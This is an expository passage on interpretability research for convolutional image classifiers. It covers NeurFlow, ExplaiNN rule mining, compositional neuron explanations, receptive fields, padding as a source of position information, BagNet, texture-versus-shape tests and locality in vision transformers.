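Even a chain of rules that holds for every image of a class would not show that the earlier neurons cause the later ones to activate. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) instead traces a class back through the layers by estimating how much neurons influence each other.

Researchers had tried to map such connections before. In the *Circuits* articles, which began in 2020, Cammarata and colleagues traced them by hand, ranking a filter's inputs by the size of their weights. Zhang and colleagues' explanatory graphs, from 2018, automatically link the visual patterns that activate filters in different layers. Cao and colleagues object that these links have no weights to measure how much one part contributes to another. Fischer and colleagues add that the graphs do not connect the filters to fully connected layers or the output.

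NeurFlow treats a whole filter as one neuron in convolutional layers. It works as follows:

1. Take images that the network assigns to one class and cut them into overlapping patches of full, half and quarter size, which gives about 2,500 patches.
2. Start with the class score as the target, and find the 50 patches that give it the highest value.
3. Estimate how much each neuron in the previous layer contributes to the target on those patches. Keep the 16 with the largest contributions, whether positive or negative. These are the target's core neurons.
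4. Treat each core neuron as a new target and repeat the process in the layer before.

Ideally, the core neurons would be the set whose removal changes the target's top 50 patches most. To measure this change, Cao and colleagues remove a set of neurons, find the new top 50 and count how many of the original patches remain. Testing every possible set is infeasible because there are about 4 × 10³⁹ ways to choose 16 neurons from a layer of 2,048.

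NeurFlow therefore estimates contributions with integrated gradients. It scales the previous layer's outputs from zero to their actual values in N = 50 steps and averages the slope of the target along the way. If a is the target's output and x is one output of a neuron in the previous layer, the contribution is

x × (1/N) × Σ from n = 1 to N of (∂a/∂x at step n)

NeurFlow adds this up over all positions and patches. For a simple example, let a = ReLU(2x − 3) and x = 2, so the target's output is 1. As x rises from 0 to 2, the output stays at zero until x reaches 1.5 and then rises with a slope of 2. The average slope is 0.5, and the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the target's whole output. Using only the slope at the end would give 2 × 2 = 4. (With 50 steps, the result is 1.04.)

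NeurFlow next sorts each neuron's top patches into clusters by how they activate the previous layer. In photographs of bees, for instance, a filter that responds to both petals and wings could have one cluster for each. Neurons with similar clusters form a group, and a neuron with several clusters can belong to several groups. This avoids the restriction that ExplaiNN's search places on tails.

The weight of the edge from a core neuron to one of the target's clusters is that neuron's contribution divided by the sum of the absolute contributions of all the core neurons. Contributions of 6, 3 and −1 would give weights of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1. A negative weight indicates inhibition. To link two groups, NeurFlow adds up the weights between their members.

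Cao and colleagues tested NeurFlow on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. They chose 50 target neurons per layer and compared each one's core neurons with 100 random sets, using sets of 10, 30 and 50 neurons. In every layer, knocking out the core neurons changed the target's top patches more, on average, than knocking out a random set. A few random sets had a larger effect than the core neurons, but by a negligible margin.

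Switching off the core neurons for 50 classes in one late layer of GoogLeNet reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the core neurons preserved much more accuracy than keeping only random ones. The results were less stable with four or eight core neurons per target than with 16.

Random neurons are a weak control, as in ExplaiNN's ablation test. Cao and colleagues also compared NeurFlow with ranking inputs by weight, as in *Circuits*. Knocking out NeurFlow's 16 core neurons left a smaller share of the original patches in the top 50 than knocking out neurons chosen by weight. The difference was 0.082 in ResNet50 (about four patches) and 0.013 in GoogLeNet (less than one patch), so the simpler method was almost as good in GoogLeNet.

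Counting the patches that remain can also give a misleading measure of a filter's influence. If knocking out a filter halves the target's output for every patch, the ranking stays the same and the filter appears to have no effect. Conversely, a filter with a tiny effect could appear influential if knocking it out swaps overlapping patches with almost equal outputs.

NeurFlow is also less suited than ExplaiNN to finding traits shared by several classes, because its patches come from one class at a time. A filter that responds to both cat faces and car fronts would look like a cat filter when NeurFlow analyzes a cat class. Someone looking for shared neurons would have to build a separate tree for each class and compare them.

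NeurFlow's analysis of bees shows how an intervention can support a claim like the one about side views of dogs. Kim and colleagues suggested in 2024, based on captions, that ResNet50 associates flower petals with bees. Cao and colleagues found groups of neurons for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees in a late layer. Most images wrongly classified as bees strongly activated the petal and background groups. Switching off either group greatly changed the predicted probabilities, and the network no longer predicted a bee. Switching off random neurons had a negligible effect.

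For the dogs, one could similarly switch off the CONV5 groups that seem to detect legs and paws. If the network relies on the side view, this should reduce its accuracy more on side-on photographs than on head-on ones.

### Fine-tuning on flowers

The petal neurons also help explain an earlier result about fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further on a new task. Fischer and colleagues compared the original VGG-S with a version that someone else had fine-tuned on the Oxford Flower dataset, a set of about 8,000 photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The supplement, *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, describes how they took groups of neurons from the fine-tuned network's rules and made prototypes for the same neurons in both networks.

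The prototypes from the two networks were almost identical. Those from the fine-tuned network had slightly more pronounced shapes and more intense colours, and both sets contained animal-like features such as eyes or beaks. Fischer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changed how the network routes existing information instead of teaching it to detect new features.

They find it intriguing that the original network already had neurons for these flowers, since it never had to classify them. But if ResNet50 learned to detect petals from ImageNet's photographs of bees, VGG-S could have done the same.

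The two networks should also be somewhat similar because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and often leaves the early layers unchanged, although the output layer has to be new because the classes are different. Even neurons that appear in no flower rule might therefore have similar prototypes in both networks. Comparing the rule neurons with randomly chosen groups would show whether the rule neurons changed unusually little.

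Training only a new output layer on the original network would be a more direct test. If the resulting network classified flowers almost as well as the fine-tuned one, the existing features would be sufficient. The flower rules can't show whether fine-tuning also rerouted information between earlier layers, because they link the labels only to the last hidden layer.

### Describing single filters with logical formulas

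Another line of work looks for compositional structure in what a single filter responds to. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, uses photographs in which people have outlined objects, parts and colours. It finds the concept whose outlines best overlap the places where the filter's output is in its top 0.5%. Mu and Andreas extended this in 2020 to formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT. The score for a formula is

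overlap = (area where the filter is active and the formula is true) / (area where at least one of these holds)

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, applied this method to weaker activations too. They divided each filter's nonzero outputs into five ranges and searched for a three-concept formula for each range. A faster search made this practical by cutting the time per formula from about an hour to under two minutes.

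Their results cast further doubt on a threshold of zero, because the weakest activations often seem to have no specific meaning. For 93% of the filters they sampled in the last layer of a ResNet18, the formula for the lowest range was generic, such as "black OR blue OR grey". The proportion was 37% in the next range and zero in the two highest. The method also returned generic formulas of this kind for untrained networks.

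Higher activation ranges often corresponded to more specific things. One filter responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its output rose, but another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of filters to be polysemantic across all ranges, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found using only the strongest activations. They caution that these judgements are subjective. The formulas also fit loosely, with an average overlap of only 0.09 even in the highest range.

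A formula such as "street AND NOT sky" describes the image content a filter responds to, but not which earlier neurons detect the street. Formulas could still help name the CONV5 groups at the end of a rule chain without relying on prototypes. They would not work in the same way for FC6 or FC7, whose neurons have no position in the image.

### Why depth helps with hierarchical data

Theoretical work offers a reason to expect networks to build objects from parts. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, a doctoral thesis, gives the example of a function

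f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = g(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄))

Here h₁ and h₂ each process one part of the input, and g combines the results. Deep networks can represent such functions with exponentially fewer parameters than shallow ones, but training may not find such a compact solution.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, which generates artificial data for studying what networks can learn. Each class label expands into s symbols, each of these expands into s more, and so on for L levels. Every symbol has m possible expansions, which are synonyms because they stand for the same symbol. With s = 2, L = 4 and m = 3, an input has 16 symbols, and each class has 3¹⁵ (about 14 million) possible inputs.

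Experiments and informal arguments led to the conjecture that the number of training examples needed grows as m^L for a deep network and as m^(s^L) for a shallow one. In this example, these are 81 and about 43 million. The expressions give only growth rates, but the gap suggests a shallow network would need to see almost every possible input.

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proved the part about deep networks under mild conditions. Low-level combinations are correlated with the label, so the first layer can learn something useful before the later layers have learned anything. Once the first layer treats synonyms alike, the next layer has a shorter and simpler input, and the process repeats. The proof applies to a convolutional network that matches the structure of the data and learns one layer at a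 time, so it does not directly cover a network like VGG-S. The part about shallow networks remained a conjecture.

But depth alone is not enough. Favero analysed extremely wide convolutional networks whose hidden features barely change during training. Even when such a network had the same layered structure as the function it was learning, the number of examples it needed grew exponentially with the size of the input. Depth's advantage therefore seems to come from learning useful features in the hidden layers. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026) still described a rigorous explanation of depth's computational advantage as a central open problem.

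The Random Hierarchy Model is much simpler than natural images, since every object divides into the same number of parts and no combination of parts is ambiguous. But Favero found evidence of a similar structure in real images by adding noise to them and removing it with an image generator. Beyond a certain amount of noise, the chance of recovering the original class dropped sharply, while fine details changed gradually. An image of a new class could therefore still contain details from the original.

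If real classes have many synonyms, mining backwards from the label could miss important parts. In the Random Hierarchy Model, a rule from a symbol to one of its m expansions has a confidence of only 1/m. With m = 3, following one expansion at each of four levels describes only 1/81 of a class's inputs. But each expansion belongs to just one symbol, so a rule from the parts to the whole has a confidence of 1. ExplaiNN can mine rules between any two sets of neurons, so it could also mine them from earlier layers to later ones.

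Researchers could also test rule chains better with the model than with photographs, because they know exactly how the model's parts fit together. They could train a convolutional network on the artificial data, mine chains in both directions and count how many of the true connections they recover in each direction.

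## Checking whether convolutional layers keep local information

Fischer and colleagues report that their rules reveal locality in convolutional layers. Locality can mean three different things:

- A neuron takes input from only part of the image.
- A smaller area within that part has most of the influence on the neuron's output.
- A filter is active at particular places in images of particular classes.

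Convolution guarantees that each neuron takes input from a limited patch, whatever the network learns. The table that ExplaiNN mines has a column for each position in a filter's map, so the rules can show where a filter is active. Because the table contains no pixels, the rules can't identify which pixels influence a neuron.

### The patch that can affect a neuron

The part of the image that can affect a neuron is its receptive field. Its width r grows from layer to layer:

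new r = old r + (k − 1) × j

Here k is the width of the layer's filters or pooling blocks, and j is the number of image pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer's input map. Both r and j start at 1, and each 2-by-2 pooling layer doubles j. The table gives the results for the MNIST network, assuming pooling after both convolutional layers.

| Layer | Calculation | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|
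| First convolutional layer | 1 + 2 × 1 | 3 × 3 |
| Pooling | 3 + 1 × 1 | 4 × 4 |
| Second convolutional layer | 4 + 2 × 2 | 8 × 8 |
| Pooling | 8 + 1 × 2 | 10 × 10 |

The description in *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules* would also fit a network that pools only after the second convolutional layer. Neurons in that layer would then have receptive fields of 5 by 5 pixels. Even an 8-by-8 field covers only 8% of a 28-by-28 image, enough for part of a stroke but not a whole digit.

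For a CONV5 neuron in VGG-S, the same formula gives a patch of 113 by 113 pixels, about a quarter of the image's area. Neighbouring patches are 12 pixels apart. A patch can contain a dog's whole head, so CONV5 neurons are much less local than those in the MNIST network.

### Influence is strongest in the middle

Some pixels in a neuron's receptive field affect its output more than others. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Luo, Li and colleagues measured how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. They call the region where pixels have a non-negligible effect the effective receptive field.

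The middle of a receptive field matters most because it has the most paths to the neuron. In one dimension, two layers of filters three pixels wide give a receptive field of five pixels. Each end pixel has one path to the neuron, the pixels next to the ends have two each, and the middle pixel has three. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has nine paths and each corner has one. The central 3-by-3 block covers 36% of the receptive field but has 49 of the 81 paths, or 60%. If all weights are equal, each pixel's share of the paths is also its share of the influence on the neuron.

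As layers accumulate, the influence approaches a bell curve. For n layers of filters of width k with equal weights and no pooling, its standard deviation is

√(n(k² − 1)/12)

With n layers of filters k pixels wide, the full receptive field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide. With filters three pixels wide, 20 layers give a receptive field of 41 pixels and a standard deviation of 3.7. With 80 layers, the receptive field grows to 161 pixels, but the standard deviation only doubles to 7.3.

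Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in a residual network for labelling street scenes. Its top neurons had receptive fields of 505 by 505 pixels. With random starting weights, the effective receptive field was only about 100 pixels across, and training increased this to almost 150.

The concentration in the middle therefore existed before training, which reduced it. A small effective receptive field is not evidence that a network has learned to process images locally. The MNIST network has only two convolutional layers, so its effective receptive field should be closer in size to the full one.

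### When distant pixels affect a neuron

In some networks, normalisation layers let information from outside a neuron's receptive field affect its output. These layers rescale activations to keep them in a similar range. One type, InstanceNorm, subtracts a filter's average over all positions and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a filter outputs 2, 3 and 10 at three positions. The average is 5, so the middle output becomes negative and the ReLU that follows switches it off. If the third output falls to 1, the average falls to 2 and the middle neuron switches on, even though its own patch hasn't changed.

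In *Spooky Action at a Distance*, Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how far normalisation can carry information. They trained a one-dimensional convolutional network to output the position of each number in a sequence of 600 random numbers. A neuron in the last layer could take input from 64 positions on either side. Without normalisation, the network could locate only the numbers near the two ends, where padding provided a clue. With InstanceNorm, its average predictions rose steadily along the whole sequence.

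Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that neurons with overlapping receptive fields pass on information by shifting the average they share, and that this happens repeatedly as the signal moves inwards. In a separate test, two sequences shared only a normalisation layer, and the network could tell them apart only when they overlapped by about half their length. The explanation also requires varied input, and constant sequences produced no communication.

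This effect probably does not change the published rules. The supplement lists no normalisation layer in the MNIST network. Many other image classifiers use BatchNorm, which averages over a batch of images during training but normally uses stored averages afterwards, and Pfrommer and colleagues found that the effect disappeared with stored averages. The effect could matter when mining rules from a network with InstanceNorm or GroupNorm, where an activation at one position may depend on the rest of the image.

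### Where the rules find activity

In the first convolutional layer of the MNIST network, the rules for filter 2 divide its map into groups of positions. One group covers the top left stroke that 4s and 9s share, and another lies at the top left of 2s and 3s. Fischer and colleagues compared these groups with two simpler pictures of the same filter. The filter's average activation for each class showed only the digit, and its prototype looked like a maze.

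Filter 36 in the second layer (called filter 32 in some captions) seems to detect horizontal edges. One group of its positions covers the top stroke of 0, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. Filter 12 in the first layer responds to the area around the digit instead of the strokes.

The rule chains that reached CONV5 in VGG-S also ended in groups at particular places. For totem poles, some filters responded to vertical structures in the centre and others to objects at the top centre. For the dogs seen from the side, the groups at the bottom seemed to respond to paws and legs, and those at the top to faces and clouds.

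ExplaiNN's tails form connected areas, even though it has no information about which columns are neighbours. This has limited significance, because neighbouring neurons would often be on together in almost any convolutional network. They share most of their input, and pen strokes are several pixels wide. In the first layer, the patches of two adjacent neurons have six of their nine pixels in common. With pooling after the first layer, adjacent neurons in the second share 48 of 64 pixels.

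The heads of these rules are more informative because they show which digits have activity in the same part of a filter's map, without anyone having to choose the combinations in advance. An average over all 4s cannot show that 4s share one stroke with 9s and another with some other digit.

### Whether the position comes from the network or the images

Fischer and colleagues write that their rules show "which convolutional filters [the network] expects to be active where". The results do not establish that the network expects this, because a convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere.

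A filter that detects horizontal edges might be applied to two classes of image, T with a bar near the top and B with a bar near the bottom. The rules would link T to positions near the top of the filter's map and B to positions near the bottom. Moving the bars in T down and those in B up would reverse these links without changing the filter's weights.

Such rules are easy to find in MNIST because its digits are all centred and of similar size, so the top strokes of a 5 and a 9 usually fall in about the same place. Photographs have regularities too, since photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, clouds are usually above it, and a standing dog's paws are near the bottom.

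We can answer much of this question for the MNIST network by simple reasoning. Each first-layer neuron's output depends only on nine pixels and the weights it shares with the rest of the map. If a digit moves two pixels to the right, all its first-layer activations therefore move two positions to the right. Padding doesn't change this, because it adds zeros and the blank background is also zero.

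In the second layer, padding could affect neurons at the very edge of the map. A first-layer filter with a positive constant outputs a positive number over blank background, but the padding around its map is zero, and a second-layer neuron at the edge can respond to that difference. The top strokes of digits are further in, so the location of filter 36's group must come from the digits.

The network can still use an activation's location, because the next layer is fully connected and has a separate weight for every position. A horizontal edge near the top can therefore have a different effect from one near the bottom. To test whether it does, one could switch off filter 36 only at the positions in the rule, and compare this with switching it off at an equal number of other positions where it is active equally often. If the first change harmed recognition of 0, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 much more,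 that would show that the network depends on the filter at those positions.

### Controls for the rule results

Fischer and colleagues report no tests with shifted images or random weights. Three controls would help separate the effects of the images, the architecture and training.

One could mine rules from the ten MNIST labels to the 784 pixels without a network, counting a pixel as on if its value is above zero. If the top left stroke of 4s and 9s also appeared as a group here, the network would not be needed to explain it.

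One could keep the architecture but replace the trained filters with random ones. A random filter usually still responds differently to strokes and background, so its rules would probably also form groups at particular places. Training might instead make filters respond more to certain kinds of stroke. To test this, one could count the filters whose groups are only on horizontal strokes, as those of filter 36 seem to be, and compare this count with the counts from several random networks.

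Shifting the photographs is a control that matters most for VGG-S. One could cut two overlapping windows from a larger photograph, the second 48 pixels lower than the first. The object would then appear 48 pixels higher in the second window, which is four positions in CONV5. If a filter's activity also moved up four positions, the image would be determining where the filter is active. If the filter stayed active only at the top centre, regardless of what was there, its activity would be tied to that position.

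Another option is to shift each image by a random amount instead of a fixed one. Suppose a thin stroke activates a neuron in 90% of a class's images. If each image then moves up or down by one of nine equally likely offsets, the stroke activates that neuron in only about 10% of them. The neuron's rule would lose most of its confidence even though the filter still detects the stroke every time.

Luo and colleagues compared the size of the effective receptive field before and after training. Their comparison is similar to the random-weight control, but it does not address the location of activity.

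### Padding reveals where the edges are

A filter in VGG-S can respond more at certain places because padding can give it information about absolute position. Neurons at the edge of the first layer receive zeros from the padding where other neurons receive pixels. This changes their outputs, which changes the inputs of neurons slightly further in at the next layer. After enough layers, the effect of the edge can reach the middle of the map.

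Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, measured how much position information trained networks contain. They froze the weights of networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained one small convolutional layer to predict each pixel's horizontal position from the networks' activations. The correct positions were the same for every image, so a photograph's content did not directly help the prediction.

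The rank correlation between predicted and actual positions was 0.742 for VGG16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152. It was 0.012 when the small layer received the photograph instead of a network's activations. ResNet-152 reached 0.987 on black images. Position was easier to read from deeper layers of VGG16, with the correlation rising from 0.101 in the first block to 0.657 in the fifth.

Removing the zero padding from VGG16 lowered the correlation from 0.742 to 0.381. This suggests padding is a major source of position information, but VGG16 had learned its weights with padding, so removing it may also have disrupted the network in other ways. Islam and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch to label the regions of an image. These scored 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without.

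In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found that zero padding gives networks more position information than several other kinds of padding, such as reflecting the image at its border. Border effects reached every part of the image. Position information helped networks label regions but could hurt performance on tasks such as recognising textures, where location should not matter.

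These findings make it plausible that a CONV5 filter in VGG-S responds to clouds mainly at the top of an image. Its neurons have large receptive fields, many of which reach the border. But although a separate layer can read position from a network, the network itself may not use that information to classify anything.

### Position after the maps are averaged

Many classifiers end by averaging each filter's map to a single number. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* that the set of active filters can still encode location after this step. They put a small CIFAR-10 picture in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to identify the cell. Averaging was the network's last step, so each filter in the final layer corresponded to one cell.

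The network located the picture correctly every time, even with 49 cells. When Islam and colleagues shuffled the averaged filter outputs before a final linear layer, location accuracy fell to 21.4% for 49 cells. Accuracy at recognizing the picture fell less, from 82.1% to 69.9%, so location depended much more than recognition on which filter produced each average.

A table with only one column per filter can therefore still contain some information about position. If one filter responds to legs at the bottom left and another to legs at the bottom right, their columns will show which side the legs are on. But the table does not include the position each filter responds to, so someone would have to work that out separately.

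Training a network to name grid cells shows what is possible with averaging, but it doesn't show what ordinary networks do. Islam and colleagues therefore also looked for position-dependent filters in a network trained to label street scenes. They compared each filter's average output for a photograph and its mirror image. The mirror image had the same objects on opposite sides, so a large difference in output suggested that the filter depended on position.

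A filter can also respond differently because it detects something asymmetric, such as an edge leaning left. To check this, the researchers mirrored the filters' weights as well and ranked the filters again. Switching off the top filters in these alternative rankings had similar effects.

The network originally scored 74.0% on a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions. Switching off the 500 most position-dependent of its 2,048 filters lowered this to 64.7%, while switching off 500 random filters lowered it to 70.5%. The researchers also identified filters that responded more strongly to pedestrians on the left, and others that responded more strongly to those on the right. Switching off the left filters harmed predictions in the left half of the image more than switching off the right filters did.

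This is closer to the shift control than the grid experiment is, and it adds an intervention. It shows that a convolutional network can rely on filters that respond more to one side of the image. But position is more useful for labelling regions of a street than for recognising a dog.

Shifting an image can also change a classifier's prediction. In the same work, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet kept its prediction for 89.5% of images after random shifts of up to 8 pixels, while one trained on CIFAR-100 did so for only 70.1%. These changes don't prove that a filter prefers certain places, because pooling and strides that skip positions can also make a network sensitive to small shifts.

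### Recognising photographs from small patches

A network could also be local in the sense that it recognises objects from small parts, wherever they appear in the image. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, tested how well such a network can perform. They replaced most of the 3-by-3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1-by-1 filters, which limited the final receptive fields to 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. The resulting network, called BagNet, computes class scores for every patch and averages them over the image.

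With 17-by-17 patches, the correct class was among BagNet's five highest scores for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-by-33 patches, which each cover 2% of the image, the figure was 87.6%. When Brendel and Bethge replaced all the patch scores with zeros and ones, accuracy fell by only three or four percentage points at some thresholds.

The patches were sometimes far from what a person would look for. BagNet recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people often hold one up for the camera. It recognised book jackets by their text and confused them with T-shirts with writing on them.

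BagNet's averaging discards the positions of patches. Its accuracy is evidence that small parts are important, but it also shows that a network can classify most ImageNet photographs without using their positions. The places where CONV5 filters are active may therefore matter little to VGG-S's predictions.

Brendel and Bethge also checked whether ordinary networks behave like BagNet. They scrambled photographs while roughly preserving their local features. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images much harder to recognize.

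In another test, Brendel and Bethge masked several separate patches of an image, first one at a time and then all together. If a network treats the patches independently, the changes in the class score from masking each patch add up to the change from masking them all. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more. BagNet is therefore a better guide to VGG-16 than to those networks. Brendel and Bethge did not test VGG-S.

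### Texture or local shape

A network that prefers small parts can be relying on textures, such as fur, or on small shapes, such as an ear. In 2019, Geirhos and others made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and convolutional networks mostly chose the class that matched the texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that those textures also contained pieces of shape and filled the background as well as the object.

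Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They cut photographs into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape too. They smoothed away texture with a filter that keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

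| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape harmed the ResNet50 with basic training far more than reducing texture did. Modern training of the same architecture more than doubled the accuracy it kept after the finer shuffle, so convolution does not determine how heavily a network relies on local shape. EfficientNet remained very sensitive to the shuffle, so training does not fully explain this reliance either.

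Patches 33 pixels wide were enough for BagNet because it learned to work with patches of that size. The pieces in the 6-by-6 grid are slightly larger, at about 37 pixels wide, but an ordinary ResNet50 may use shapes that are wider than that and still fit within the 75-pixel pieces of the coarser grid. This could explain why the 28% differs from BagNet's results.

Shuffling also cuts through features and creates false edges. A 6-by-6 grid has ten internal lines and a 3-by-3 grid has only four, so the cuts may cause some of the extra damage. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts can affect the results. They also chose mainly photographs that a ResNet50 had classified most confidently, so the percentages may not apply to harder images.

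If VGG-S resembles the ResNet50 with basic training, one would expect its CONV5 filters to detect local shapes such as ears, paws and vertical edges. The result does not show whether those shapes need to appear in a particular place.

### Local information in vision transformers

Vision transformers are a useful comparison because they can combine information from distant parts of an image starting in the first layer. *Do Vision Transformers See like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu et al., 2021) found that their representations were more uniform across layers than those of convolutional networks, partly because of self-attention, which lets each part of an image draw on any other. The transformers still preserved spatial information from the input, so this ability is not unique to convolutional networks, though how much they preserved depended on how they produced their classification.

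Walmer and colleagues (2023) found in *Teaching Matters* that the order in which transformers process local and global information depends on how they were trained. According to *MFil-Mamba* (2026), ResNet-50 has a highly localised effective receptive field, while that of the transformer DeiT-S extends across the image but is strongest in the centre. The receptive field of Swin-T, a transformer that restricts attention to windows, is also local.

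*VisionHOPE* (2026) also found a localised pattern in ResNet-50 after averaging over 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Its measurements start from the middle of the second block of layers, so they do not show how far influence extends in the final layers. Both comparisons rely on pictures of effective receptive fields and use them to promote a new architecture with wider fields.

Attention can become local even when the architecture does not require it. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) examined two image generators and measured the smallest square around each position that contained at least 80% of its attention. In most layers, this square was less than 20 positions wide in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and less than 15 in PixArt. A small square is weaker evidence of locality in layers whose maps are themselves small. However, replacing all of Stable Diffusion's self-attention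 with attention to a 13-by-13 neighbourhood preserved the quality of its images, which supports the finding.

Rules mined from a transformer could therefore test whether the network has learned locality, which rules from a convolutional network cannot do. If rules between adjacent layers mostly linked neighbouring parts of the image, the architecture alone would not explain this pattern. One would still have to compare the trained network with a randomly initialised one, because neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to look alike.
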